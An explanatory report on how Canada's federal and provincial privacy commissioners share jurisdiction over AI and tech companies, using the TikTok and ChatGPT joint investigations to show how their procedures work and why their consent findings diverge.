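# Coordinating Overlapping Regulators to Oversee AI in Federal States

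## Why does one AI system answer to several regulators in a federation?

When a person in Vancouver asks ChatGPT about a medical problem, two Canadian statutes apply to what OpenAI does with the conversation, even though the company has its headquarters in San Francisco. One is the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA, the national law on how businesses handle personal information. The other is British Columbia's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2003). A federal commissioner enforces the first and a provincial commissioner enforces the second, and neither answers to the other.

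Concurrent jurisdiction is the legal authority of two or more regulators over the same company and conduct. It is common in federations, where the national government and the provinces or states each make their own laws. AI products often fall under it because companies usually release them everywhere at once. ChatGPT had several million monthly users in Canada by January 2024, with a significant user base in each of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, according to OpenAI figures in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026-IR-01* (2026). One federal and three provincial privacy authorities wrote that report together after investigating OpenAI, and they reached different conclusions under their four laws.

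### How a federation divides the power to make law

Canada's Constitution Act, 1867 divides subjects between the federal Parliament and the provinces. Section 92(13) gives the provinces power over "property and civil rights", which covers most private dealings, such as a contract between a shop and its customer. Section 91(2) gives Parliament power over trade and commerce. Parliament also governs certain industries outright, including banks, airlines and telecommunications companies, which Canadian lawyers call federal works, undertakings and businesses.

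Canada's constitution does not list privacy as either a federal or a provincial power. The provinces legislate on it under their power over property and civil rights, and Parliament does so under its powers over trade and commerce and federally regulated industries. Both have a fair case, because a company's file on a customer in Kelowna is part of a private dealing in British Columbia and also a small part of a national data market.

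The lists worked tolerably well for things that stay in one place, but data moves, so regulators have had to pick rules for deciding where it is. In the ChatGPT case, Quebec's authority reasoned that an invasion of privacy happens where the individual lives, so residence in Quebec is a sufficient link. Alberta's commissioner held that an organization that collects personal information in Alberta must follow Alberta's law throughout the organization. The federal commissioner relied on a court ruling that online communications occur "both here and there". Each rule is reasonable by itself, but overlap is certain when they all apply to a company with users in every province.

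AI fits the lists even less well than a customer file does. A developer trains a model once, on text from all over the world, and offers it across the country, so a provincial rule about training data is hard to confine to that province. The same chatbot might also answer questions for a bank, which is a federal matter, and summarize notes for a hospital, which is a provincial one. Giving one level of government authority over all AI would take part of banking or part of health care away from the other.

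Canadian courts have mostly declined to force a choice between federal and provincial laws. They apply a principle called cooperative federalism, under which judges should read the laws so that both can operate together.

### Canada's four private-sector privacy laws

Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, has governed personal information in commercial activity since 2001. Three provinces also have general private-sector privacy laws, each with its own regulator.

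| Law | Where it applies | Who enforces it | Can the enforcer issue binding orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA (federal) | Provinces with no similar law, the three territories, federal industries, and data that crosses a provincial or national border | Privacy Commissioner of Canada | No, only recommendations |
| Act Respecting the Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector | Most organizations within Quebec | Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec | Yes |
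| Personal Information Protection Act (British Columbia) | Most organizations within British Columbia | Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia | Yes |
| Personal Information Protection Act (Alberta) | Most organizations within Alberta | Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta | Yes |

As the last column shows, the three provincial authorities have order-making power, but the federal one does not. This power lets a regulator issue binding orders rather than just recommendations.

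What keeps the four laws from colliding is a device in section 26 of PIPEDA. The federal cabinet may exempt organizations from the federal law if it is satisfied that a "substantially similar" provincial law applies to them. A substantially similar law is a provincial privacy law that Ottawa accepts as a match for the federal one, so that it replaces the federal law inside that province. The federal commissioner's guide for businesses, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Provincial laws that may apply instead of PIPEDA*, sets out the test. The provincial law must:

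- give equal privacy protection;
- contain PIPEDA's ten fair information principles, which include consent and accuracy;
- provide for independent oversight and redress, with a power to investigate;
- allow organizations to handle personal information only for appropriate or legitimate purposes.

A provincial law can pass this test without copying PIPEDA's wording, so regulators applying similar laws can reach different conclusions about the same product. For example, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* explains that the British Columbia and Alberta commissioners reached a harsher result than the federal commissioner because their provinces' laws set different criteria for consent.

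Once the cabinet is satisfied, it issues an exemption order. The Government of Canada's *Organizations in the Province of British Columbia Exemption Order* (2004) exempts organizations to which British Columbia's law applies, other than federal industries, but only for the collection, use and disclosure of personal information that occurs within the province. Alberta has a counterpart, the Government of Canada's *Organizations in the Province of Alberta Exemption Order* (2004).

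Under section 3(2)(c) of British Columbia's own Act, the provincial law does not apply to a collection, use or disclosure of personal information if the federal law applies to it. Together, the order and this clause seem to put each act of data handling under one law, with the provincial law covering what happens inside British Columbia and PIPEDA covering what crosses the border. The company still has to obey both laws because it handles data both within the province and across the border.

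The federal guide illustrates this with a counselling firm in British Columbia that serves an airline's employees. Because an airline is a federal industry, the firm's contract obliges it to follow PIPEDA for those employees. The firm follows provincial law for the rest of its business, and it can manage both by keeping two sets of files.

The Vancouver conversation shows why a chatbot company's position is more difficult. Both laws exempt individuals acting for purely personal or domestic purposes, which covers the user but not OpenAI. The provincial law applies when OpenAI collects the user's message in British Columbia, and PIPEDA applies when the message travels to the United States. OpenAI also uses some of its users' conversations for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a developer refines a model's behaviour. If it uses this one, information from inside the province goes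 into a model that people use everywhere, and it is no longer obvious which commissioner should ask about it. OpenAI argued that only one of them has jurisdiction under section 3(2)(c). British Columbia's commissioner rejected that reading, and the two offices continued working together.

#### Provinces without a law, and companies without an office

The federal privacy law, PIPEDA, applies in the seven provinces that have no general private-sector privacy law, including Ontario, according to guidance from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Ontario, New Brunswick, Nova Scotia and Newfoundland and Labrador also have health information laws that the federal government accepts as substantially similar to PIPEDA. A Toronto clinic therefore follows Ontario's health law for its patient files, while a Toronto shop follows PIPEDA for its customer list. PIPEDA also covers organizations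 in the Northwest Territories, Yukon and Nunavut because Canadian law treats them as federally regulated.

Canadian regulators use a different test for foreign companies. PIPEDA applies to an organization abroad, even one without an office in Canada, if it has a "real and substantial connection" to the country. For OpenAI, the authorities cited its paid subscribers in Canada, terms of service that cover users in Canada, and a steady flow of personal information between the two countries, among other things. They also counted the Canadian data that OpenAI gathered for training before it released ChatGPT. This matters for AI in particular because much of what regulators might object to happens before a product has customers.

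#### A bill that would redraw the federal part

Parliament may soon replace the federal half of this arrangement. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36*, which the government introduced on June 15, 2026, would repeal the privacy part of PIPEDA and enact a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. According to the Department of Justice Canada, enforcement would move from the present commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. The bill keeps the "substantially similar" mechanism, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. But existing recognitions may not carry over. Another law firm's analysis, MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada's proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations*, concludes that the federal law would prevail in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta unless Ottawa recognized their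 laws again under the new Act.

The bill would also state expressly that the federal law covers personal information that an organization collects, uses or discloses across provincial or national borders. *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026), a privacy lawyer's commentary, notes that this clause is not limited to commercial activity and raises the case of an Alberta company that collects information from a resident of British Columbia. Two provincial laws might cover that transaction today, and under a broad reading of the clause the federal law would apply too. The bill could therefore simplify federal enforcement but increase overlap for transactions that cross provincial borders.

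None of this is law yet. In August 2026 the parliamentary record showed no second-reading debate on *Bill C-36* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), and two earlier attempts at reform, in 2020 and 2022, failed to pass. A compliance letter from Meta, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) published on December 3, describes the present commissioner as still overseeing PIPEDA. The 2022 attempt included a separate AI statute, but Bill C-36 does not. For now, privacy law is one of the main tools Canadian regulators have for dealing with a company like OpenAI, which is why privacy commissioners are so prominent in the Canadian case.

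### The United States and Germany

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission, a national agency, brings privacy cases under its general power to police unfair or deceptive business practices. Many states have also passed privacy, consumer and AI laws, usually enforced by the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. One company can therefore face several regulators over the same conduct, as Facebook did after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of millions of its users. Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion in 2019. In 2026 the company, now called Meta, agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 48 states, and a couple of months later a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion to New Mexico alone, according to Digital Journal's *Judge orders Meta to pay $25 bn to New Mexico in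 Cambridge Analytica case* (2026). A jury had found that Meta misled consumers about privacy, according to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers*. The sums are not strictly comparable because the states' settlement also covered other allegations, but New Mexico won more by itself than the 48 states accepted together. The 2019 federal settlement did not protect Meta from either state action.

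Congress can end this kind of overlap through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating air fares. Whether federal law should displace state AI laws in the same way is now disputed. The Canadian mechanism works in roughly the opposite direction. With Ottawa's consent, a provincial law that is substantially similar to the federal law replaces it within the province.

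In Germany, each of the sixteen states has a data protection authority that supervises most private companies there, while a federal commissioner supervises federal bodies and telecommunications companies. They all apply the same main law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, so their problem is agreeing on what it means.

### From privacy to frontier AI

When regulators overlap, companies may have to answer the same questions several times. Overlap also carries two risks for the public. The first is forum shopping, in which a company chooses the regulator or court it expects to be most lenient. A chatbot developer might, for instance, put its German office in the state with the least active data protection authority. The second is a regulatory gap, in which no regulator has the authority, evidence or remedy to deal with harmful conduct. Having many regulators doesn't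 prevent gaps if they all regulate the same thing. If a model helps someone write malicious software without involving anyone's personal information, four privacy commissioners could have jurisdiction over the company that made the model and still have no ground to act on that conduct, leaving a gap unless another body has the power to act.

The example matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, such as the newest ones behind ChatGPT. Laws often define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Canadian authorities examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and outside estimates put even GPT-4 at about a fifth of that threshold. They opened their joint investigation in May 2023 and published the result three years later, after OpenAI had retired those models. That pace may be acceptable for changing how a company handles personal data, but it is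 much less so if the concern is a dangerous capability in a model already on the market.

Two questions need separate answers. The first is whether coordination between overlapping regulators works for privacy, where they have two decades of practice and a shared body of law. The second is whether the same methods would work for frontier AI, where the harms may have nothing to do with personal information and a handful of companies hold most of the evidence.

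## How do several privacy authorities run one investigation?

Canada's privacy commissioners handle their biggest shared cases through joint investigations, in which several authorities run one inquiry but each decides under its own statute. They publish the facts, conclusions and recommendations in a report of findings.

Commissioners need legal permission to investigate together because they have a duty of secrecy. Section 20 of PIPEDA forbids the federal commissioner and staff from disclosing what they learn on the job unless an exception applies. Without an exception for the provinces, a federal investigator could not show a company's internal records to a counterpart in British Columbia.

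### The power to share a file

Section 23 of PIPEDA lets the federal commissioner consult any provincial official with similar duties, in order to protect personal information "in as consistent a manner as possible". This wording has been in force since April 2011, according to the Government of Canada. The commissioner can do this on their own judgment or at the request of an "interested person", which presumably includes a company that wants to avoid answering the same questions twice.

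The section also lets the offices make written agreements to coordinate their activities, settle how to handle a complaint that concerns more than one of them, publish guidelines, and draft model contracts for data that crosses a border. They can also agree on a procedure for sharing information. Once they have one, the federal commissioner may share any information that could be relevant to a current or potential investigation or could help either office do its work.

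That condition is easy to meet, and the main limits apply after the commissioner shares the information. The procedure must restrict the recipient to using the information for the purpose for which it was first shared, and must require the recipient to keep it confidential and get the commissioner's express consent before passing it on.

Consulting, making agreements and sharing information are all optional, because the Canadian Act uses "may" for each. A province therefore cannot use section 23 to demand a federal file, and the federal commissioner does not have to wait for a province before acting.

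British Columbia's Act, as published by BC Publications, gives the provincial commissioner matching powers. Section 36 allows the commissioner to exchange information with counterparts in Ottawa or other provinces and make agreements with them on coordination and complaints. Section 41 requires secrecy except for disclosures made under an information-sharing agreement, so a written agreement allows the offices' staff to share information they must otherwise keep secret.

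Secrecy rules still limit what the offices can disclose outside the group. Both Acts let a commissioner disclose what is necessary to establish the grounds for a report's findings, which is how a company's internal figures can become public. But both bar commissioners and their staff from giving evidence about their work in most legal proceedings. As PIPEDA is worded, a federal investigator could not testify in a British Columbia court reviewing a British Columbia order, so each office is wise to keep a record that its own staff can defend.

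### The memorandum of understanding

The federal, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec privacy offices work together under the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Memorandum of Understanding with Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec*. The heads of the four offices signed it between March 24 and April 4, 2022. Its preamble states that all four privacy statutes provide for consultation and collaboration. For years, the arrangement included only the federal, Alberta and British Columbia commissioners, who revised their agreement in 2014 (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioners formalize cooperation*, 2014). The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia describes the 2022 agreement as building on the 2014 version.

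The memorandum created a Domestic Enforcement Collaboration Forum, where senior enforcement staff from each office meet at least four times a year. They work out who has jurisdiction over a matter, transfer complaints to the right office and update each other on cases that interest more than one office. Such a case can become a parallel investigation, in which offices examine the same matter separately but coordinate, or a joint one. To choose between the two, they may compare case files, including personal information where necessary, to see whether they have received complaints about the same matter.

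An office that receives confidential material must get written consent from the office that supplied it before disclosing it, unless the law requires disclosure. Draft reports remain the property of the office that wrote them. Any member can leave on a month's notice but must still follow the confidentiality rules.

The memorandum does not provide for a lead authority, meaning one regulator that handles a case on behalf of others with an interest in it. It also has no voting rule or timetable for joint cases, and each office pays for its own participation. If staff disagree, the dispute goes to the commissioners, with no outside arbitrator. Disagreement is less likely to break up an investigation than these gaps suggest, because the offices can write different conclusions in the same report, as they did for ChatGPT.

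### Opening a case

An investigation can begin with a complaint or on an office's own initiative. British Columbia's commissioner, for example, may investigate without a complaint if there are reasonable grounds to believe an organization is breaking the law. A complaint can also lead an office to open a broader investigation on its own initiative. The federal office began looking into OpenAI in April 2023 because one person had complained about the use of their information. A month later it closed that complaint and opened a broader investigation with the three provinces, citing the effect of generative AI on all Canadians, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

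The TikTok case, which started a few months earlier, shows the whole procedure. TikTok is a short-video platform that reported 14 million monthly users in Canada in November 2024. Its operator there, TikTok Pte. Ltd., is incorporated in Singapore and belongs to the ByteDance group. The four offices opened their investigation on February 23, 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

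The four privacy offices that investigated TikTok each opened their own investigation, then worked together. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of TikTok Pte. Ltd* (2025) cites a separate legal power for each office and says they proceeded jointly to combine their expertise and resources and to avoid duplicating their own efforts and TikTok's. Because each office had its own investigation, each kept its own powers, and one office's withdrawal would not have ended the case for the others.

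The offices then limited the investigation to how TikTok used personal information to target advertising and to choose which videos people see, with particular attention to children. They left out national security. Other agencies were already examining that risk, and the federal government banned TikTok from its own devices in the month the investigation opened.

### One body of evidence

Investigators took written submissions from TikTok and interviewed several employees of TikTok and related companies, in Toronto and online, with a court reporter present. They also visited TikTok's Toronto offices for demonstrations of its systems, tested the app and website themselves, and consulted public sources. The report attributes this work to "the Offices" without showing which office led which part. The division of work is slightly clearer in the ChatGPT case, because the team tested the product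 in the federal office's technical laboratory.

TikTok's written answers included a 31-page table of the kinds of data it collects about users. The visit revealed that its advertising portal offered the hashtags "#transgendergirl" and "#transgendersoftiktok" as targeting options, which the company had not volunteered. TikTok had said that it prevents advertisers from targeting people by gender identity, and staff could not explain why the hashtags were available. TikTok later removed them and stated that no Canadian campaign had used them since the start of 2023, the earliest year for which it had data. All four offices could rely on this discovery, which an office working only from written answers might easily have missed.

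The case centred on evidence about children. TikTok's terms exclude children under 13, or under 14 in Quebec. The only barrier at sign-up was that TikTok asked for a date of birth, which a child could get past by lying. After that, TikTok relied on moderators to review accounts that other users had reported or that software had flagged for phrases such as "I am in grade 3".

TikTok's own figures show that many children got through. It removed 412,241 Canadian accounts in 2021 as probably belonging to children under 13, 506,363 in 2022 and 579,306 in 2023. In the last quarter of 2023, user reports led to 129,105 removals and the keyword software to 25,462, so users found more than four-fifths of the accounts in these removals.

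Neither method works well on a child who only watches. TikTok reported that 73.5% of its users in Canada do not post videos and 59.2% do not comment. The offices concluded that many more children were probably using the platform undetected, which TikTok called speculative. The offices had no direct count of children, and the removal figures don't provide one because one child can open several accounts. But the inference is fair, since the detection system depended on behaviour that most users do not engage in.

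TikTok also used better tools for other purposes. It analysed faces and voices to find people under 18 on its livestreaming service. Three other models estimated users' ages for tasks such as recommending videos and selling advertising. An employee told investigators that, to their knowledge, the company had not considered building similar tools to find underage users elsewhere on the platform.

All four offices found that TikTok had no legitimate need to collect children's information for advertising and recommendations. The company argued that the collection was unintentional, but this did not change the finding. Consent could not have changed it either, because under these laws consent does not make an inappropriate purpose appropriate.

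### The preliminary report and the company's reply

Before publishing anything, the offices send the company a preliminary report with their findings, reasons and recommendations. The company can correct facts, dispute the legal analysis and propose remedies. This stage produces much of the practical result.

The offices' first recommendation was that TikTok stop using Canadians' personal information for targeted advertising and personalized content, at least until it had shown that it could keep children off the platform. TikTok replied that it could not do this technically or operationally because such processing is integral to its service. It disputed most of the findings but offered to carry out the other recommendations. The offices accepted a settlement that did not include the halt.

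The offices were firmer about detecting children. TikTok first proposed two new models, one to analyse faces in posted videos and viewing behaviour, and another to analyse the text users write. When the offices questioned its employees, TikTok acknowledged that the two models would be largely ineffective at finding children who watch without posting or commenting. The offices judged the proposal inadequate and asked for more. TikTok then committed to a third model, built on patterns of behaviour from underage accounts it had already identified, and said this was an industry first as far as it knew.

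The company made other commitments too:

- to stop advertisers from targeting users under 18 except by generic data such as language and approximate location, which it did on April 1, 2025;
- to publish a plain-language privacy summary for teenagers and send them a video on the same subject;
- to explain more prominently its use of biometric information, such as facial analysis, and the possibility that people in China may process users' data;
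- to test its communications for young people with youth focus groups in English and French.

Whether this was a good agreement depends on what the offices could have imposed without it. Only the provincial authorities can issue orders, and each order covers only that province's part of the problem, whereas the negotiated commitment covered every Canadian user.

### One report and four laws

The final report came out on September 23, 2025, 31 months after the case began. The four offices share one account of the facts, but their legal analysis differs where their statutes differ. They reached the same result on children's data under different provisions. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices analyzed consent together, relying partly on guidelines they had already issued jointly. They found that neither adults nor teenagers had given meaningful consent, because TikTok did not explain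 clearly enough how it profiled them.

Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information wrote its own analysis because Quebec's law imposes a duty to inform people where the other three laws require consent. Quebec's law also requires companies to leave profiling functions off until a person activates them, and to set a product's privacy settings to the highest level by default. The Commission found that TikTok had breached all of these requirements.

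TikTok answered that Quebec had modelled the default-settings rule on European law and that TikTok's Canadian settings matched its European ones. The Commission disagreed, because the two laws use different wording. TikTok then offered a "Privacy Settings Check-up" to help people review and change their settings. It offered this to all Canadian users, so a rule in one province led to a new feature for the whole country. The feature does not itself change the defaults, which are what the Quebec rule is about. The Commission still called it a positive measure and joined the other authorities in treating the case as settled for now.

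### After the report

The offices' formal conclusion was "well-founded and conditionally resolved". "Well-founded" means they found a breach of the law. "Conditionally resolved" means the offices accept the changes the company has promised, but the company has not finished making them.

TikTok agreed to send the offices monthly progress reports and privacy assessments of each new detection model, and to complete most of the work within six months. The model for children who only watch videos was still in development when the report came out, so the offices' 2025 conclusion rested partly on an untried tool. The model was due by March 31, 2026, and its test results were due within six months of launch. The offices could therefore receive the last evidence on whether the main remedy works as late as September 2026, more than three and a half years after they opened the case.

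OpenAI reports on its commitments quarterly instead of monthly, and Alberta and British Columbia joined in the monitoring even though they had found the complaint unresolved. Monitoring seems to depend less on the offices agreeing about the law than the other parts of the procedure do.

### Seven joint investigations

The table lists the main joint investigations that have produced a report since 2019. In all seven, the offices found that the company had broken the law. Lengths are approximate and run from the month the investigation opened.

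| Company and subject | Offices | Opened | Report | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: users' data that reached Cambridge Analytica | Federal, British Columbia | March 2018 | April 2019 | 13 months | Unresolved; Facebook rejected the findings |
| AggregateIQ: voter data in political campaigns | Federal, British Columbia | April 2018 | November 2019 | 19 months | The company agreed to follow the recommendations |
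| Cadillac Fairview: facial analysis of shoppers in malls | Federal, Alberta, British Columbia | August 2018 | October 2020 | 26 months | Resolved; the company had stopped the practice |
| Clearview AI: facial recognition built on images from the web | All four | February 2020 | February 2021 | 12 months | Unresolved; Clearview rejected the findings |
| Tim Hortons: location tracking in a restaurant app | All four | June 2020 | June 2022 | 24 months | Conditionally resolved |
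| TikTok: profiling of users, including children | All four | February 2023 | September 2025 | 31 months | Conditionally resolved |
| ChatGPT: personal information in training data and answers | All four | May 2023 | May 2026 | 36 months | Conditionally resolved for the federal office; unresolved for Alberta and British Columbia; mixed for Quebec |

A typical case takes about two years, and the two most recent took longer than any before them. The federal and British Columbia offices took part in all seven cases. Alberta has joined every case since Cadillac Fairview, and Quebec every case since Clearview AI. Quebec was already working on joint investigations two years before it signed the memorandum, which suggests the agreement formalized an existing practice.

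The outcomes depend heavily on the company. Facebook and Clearview AI rejected the findings, and both disputes went to court. The other five companies made changes or promised to, though OpenAI did not do enough to satisfy every office.

### What joining saves and what it may cost

The main benefit of a joint investigation, less duplication, is fairly well documented. TikTok dealt with one investigating team, one preliminary report and one combined list of recommendations, where four separate investigations could have produced four of each. In the ChatGPT case, the provinces could also use the federal laboratory.

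The memorandum lists less duplication as an objective, and the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Announcement* (2022) suggests that collaboration can benefit organizations by streamlining investigations. These are the hopes of the offices that designed the system, and neither document gives figures for the time or money saved.

Judging from the procedure, joint investigations are likely to face delays. The four offices publish together, the memorandum sets no deadlines, and some steps need everyone's agreement. In the TikTok case, for example, the offices recommended that the company's plans for testing its age checks be subject to approval by each of them. An office that is short of staff or has a harder statute to apply could therefore hold up the others.

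The table only weakly supports this. The two cases with just two offices were fairly quick, at 13 and 19 months, and the two longest involved all four. But the fastest of the seven, Clearview AI, also involved all four. It concerned a single practice by a company that soon made its refusal clear. TikTok and OpenAI had far more complicated products and spent months negotiating remedies, which would take time even with a single regulator.

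In the ChatGPT case, the team finished testing the product in May 2024, and the report appeared two years later. In between, the offices wrote their preliminary report, met OpenAI several times and assessed measures the company had only recently introduced. The published account does not separate the time the offices spent agreeing with one another from the time they spent dealing with OpenAI.

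## What did four Canadian authorities decide about ChatGPT, and why did they differ?

The four offices agreed that OpenAI had broken Canadian privacy law when it trained the first models behind ChatGPT, but disagreed about whether it had since fixed the problems. The federal commissioner concluded that it had, provided it kept its promises. British Columbia and Alberta concluded that it had not, and Quebec's conclusions varied by issue. The offices explained their reasoning in a single report, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published on May 6, 2026 as PIPEDA Findings #2026-002.

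### What the offices examined

The complaint alleged that OpenAI was collecting, using and disclosing personal information without consent. *Canada's federal privacy commissioner investigating OpenAI* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported the complaint on April 4, 2023, about four months after ChatGPT came out. When the provinces joined the case in May, the four authorities limited it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They excluded OpenAI's image and video products and anything other companies build with its models. They did not assess later models, but they considered the new safeguards that OpenAI said it had applied to them.

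The offices divided the case into seven issues: whether OpenAI had an appropriate purpose, obtained valid consent, was open enough about its practices, ensured reasonable accuracy, gave people workable ways to see and correct their information, limited how long it kept data, and was properly accountable for all of this.

OpenAI answered in writing through its lawyers and supplied the results of its own internal tests. Investigators interviewed several employees at the company's San Francisco headquarters, at the federal office in Gatineau, Quebec, and online. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the federal laboratory. Acting as ordinary users, they created accounts, exported their data and tried to find out whom ChatGPT treated as a public figure.

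The four authorities could not check for themselves how well OpenAI's filters worked, because the company refused them access to its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. This matters more for the federal conclusion that OpenAI has fixed the problem, which depends on the company's tests of its own tool, than for the findings against the company, many of which follow from its own admissions. In a separate investigation, OpenAI is now challenging a British Columbia order for documents about a mass shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

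### Collecting too much

OpenAI trained its models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns the patterns of language by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. More than 99% of that text, trillions of words, came from public websites. OpenAI collected it with its own web crawler and from archives such as Common Crawl, which has copied over 250 billion web pages since 2008. OpenAI licensed the rest from publishers and other suppliers. In fine-tuning, it refined the models with examples written by human trainers and a sample of users' conversations.

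The company removed some websites before training, such as those with pirated or adult content and, for GPT-4, sites that compile personal details. It did not remove social media or websites for children, and the offices thought the data probably also included discussion forums. They concluded that the data must have included medical information, political opinions and information about children, some of it posted by other people.

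All four offices accepted that building a chatbot is a legitimate purpose, and Quebec's Commission also accepted OpenAI's argument that a model needs examples of how personal information fits into sentences. But all four found the collection from the web too broad. They rejected OpenAI's claim that the personal information was "incidental" to its need for varied text, because OpenAI had collected so much of it.

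OpenAI also argued that there was no less intrusive way to build a capable model. The offices replied that the company had since developed a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers before training, and reasoned that it could therefore have done the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at comparable cost. That is probably the weakest step in their reasoning. OpenAI (2025) describes building a tool of this kind, called Privacy Filter, with its most advanced language models, which it did not have when it trained the earlier ones. It would have been easier to argue that OpenAI could have left out children's websites, since that required no new technology.

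The offices reached the opposite conclusion about users' conversations. They found OpenAI's practice proportionate because the company had used only a small sample, detached it from users' accounts and run it through a third-party filter. Whether users had consented was a separate issue.

### Openness, accuracy and the rest

OpenAI told the public that it trained ChatGPT partly on "publicly available" information from the internet. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices found this too vague, because readers might not realize that it could include an old forum post by or about them. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI gave no details in its GPT-4 technical report of how it had built the dataset. Its privacy policy was not available in French until May 2024.

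To assess accuracy, the offices started with OpenAI's own tests in nine subject areas. GPT-4 scored 70% to 80%, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. From this, the offices calculated that 20% to 50% of answers were wrong, depending on the version and subject. OpenAI objected that the tests did not measure overall accuracy or accuracy about people. The objection is fair, but the company had no test of accuracy about people to offer. It cited an outside study that found a 3% error rate, but that study measured only how faithfully models summarize a document they are given.

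OpenAI later published such tests. On one test designed to provoke errors about individuals, its models averaged 41% accuracy without web access. GPT-5-Thinking, a newer model, made errors in 0.7% to 3.7% of cases on different tests. The two sets of figures don't measure the same thing, but the offices accepted that OpenAI had reduced its models' errors.

The authorities' findings on accuracy also differed because their statutes differ. The federal and Alberta offices found a breach of their accuracy rules. British Columbia found one only where someone used ChatGPT's output to make a decision about a person, or where the information went to another organization. Quebec's rule applies only to decisions about people, and the Commission found no evidence that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information to make such decisions.

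All four offices found that people could not properly see, correct or delete their information. Users could download their account data, but most people would struggle to open or read the files, which had names like "model_comparisons.json". For training data, OpenAI would act only on information that it could tie to one person, usually through an email address or phone number. Someone with a common name could learn only whether the name appeared. The company said it could not remove a person's information from a finished model, because each piece of training text slightly changes billions of numbers in the model. It could only stop ChatGPT from mentioning the information and filter it out of future training.

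The offices also found that OpenAI had released the models without a formal policy on how long to keep personal information. It kept raw web data for as long as it needed it to train new models, and it kept training conversations for up to three years. To support their finding on accountability, the offices cited a cofounder's 2023 remark to a magazine that factuality had been the company's biggest concern before the launch. OpenAI had gone ahead because ChatGPT seemed somewhat more factual than rival models. The company didn't dispute the remark but argued that the offices should not rely on it.

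### Four outcomes

| Authority | Conclusion | Left unresolved | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal commissioner | Well-founded and conditionally resolved | Nothing, if OpenAI keeps its promises | New safeguards and wider public awareness allow OpenAI to rely on implied consent for its current models |
| British Columbia | Well-founded and unresolved | Consent | People did not give their information to OpenAI for training, or receive notice from it |
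| Alberta | Well-founded and unresolved | Consent | The same, under a similar provision |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purpose, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention; no finding on openness or accuracy | Consent and retention | OpenAI had not shown that people were informed or had consented, and had not told users that it would keep their data as a historical reference |

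The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists only consent as unresolved in Quebec, but in the full report the Commission also counts retention.

### One forum post under four consent rules

Suppose a woman wrote on a public online health forum in 2015 that she had diabetes, and a crawler later copied the page for training. Anyone could read her post, but that does not by itself let OpenAI use it. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia laws exempt "publicly available" information from the consent requirement, but their regulations define the term narrowly. British Columbia's, for instance, covers directories, registries and publications but not social media. Quebec's law does not treat information as public merely because it is on the web. Under all four laws, OpenAI therefore has to show that she consented or, in some cases in Quebec, that she was properly informed.

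The federal law, PIPEDA, allows implied consent, which an organization infers from the circumstances. Under guidelines shared by the federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices, "organizations must generally obtain express consent" if the information is sensitive, if the use goes beyond what the person would reasonably expect, or if it creates a meaningful risk of significant harm. A diagnosis is sensitive, and nobody writing in 2015 could have expected their post to help train a chatbot. OpenAI cited a recent Alberta court decision, which held that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to find their posts. The offices answered that search engines were long established and led people to existing pages, while ChatGPT was new and generated new text. On this reasoning, OpenAI had no valid consent to use the post for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

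The federal commissioner took a different view of the company's current models. OpenAI now masks the names of private individuals before training, so a post about diabetes should enter the training data without revealing whose it is. The public also knows far more about how companies train chatbots than it did in 2022. For these reasons the commissioner accepted that OpenAI "may rely on implied consent in this context".

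Section 8 of British Columbia's Act does not use the term "implied consent", but it offers two routes to consent that could apply here. First, the law deems a person to have consented if the purpose would be "obvious to a reasonable person" and the person "voluntarily provides the personal information to the organization for that purpose". The woman gave her information to a forum, to talk about diabetes, and gave none to OpenAI. Second, an organization can notify people of its purpose and give them a reasonable chance to decline. OpenAI never notified her, and it told the offices that it cannot identify and locate the people in its raw data.

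The provincial test concerns how OpenAI obtained the post, so masking her name does not help the company meet it. OpenAI still collects and keeps the raw text before it masks anything. Greater public awareness of AI does not help either, because a post on a health forum is still not information given to OpenAI.

Under Alberta's law, a person must have voluntarily provided the information "to the organization for that purpose", and it must be reasonable that someone would do so. Alberta has a similar notice route, with the same outcome. Unlike British Columbia's section 8, Alberta's Act also provides that if someone agrees to let one organization disclose information to another for a particular purpose, they are deemed to have consented to its collection by the second. A forum whose members had agreed to share their posts for AI training might therefore be able to license those posts to OpenAI.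 The provision would not cover a web crawler that copies pages without such an agreement.

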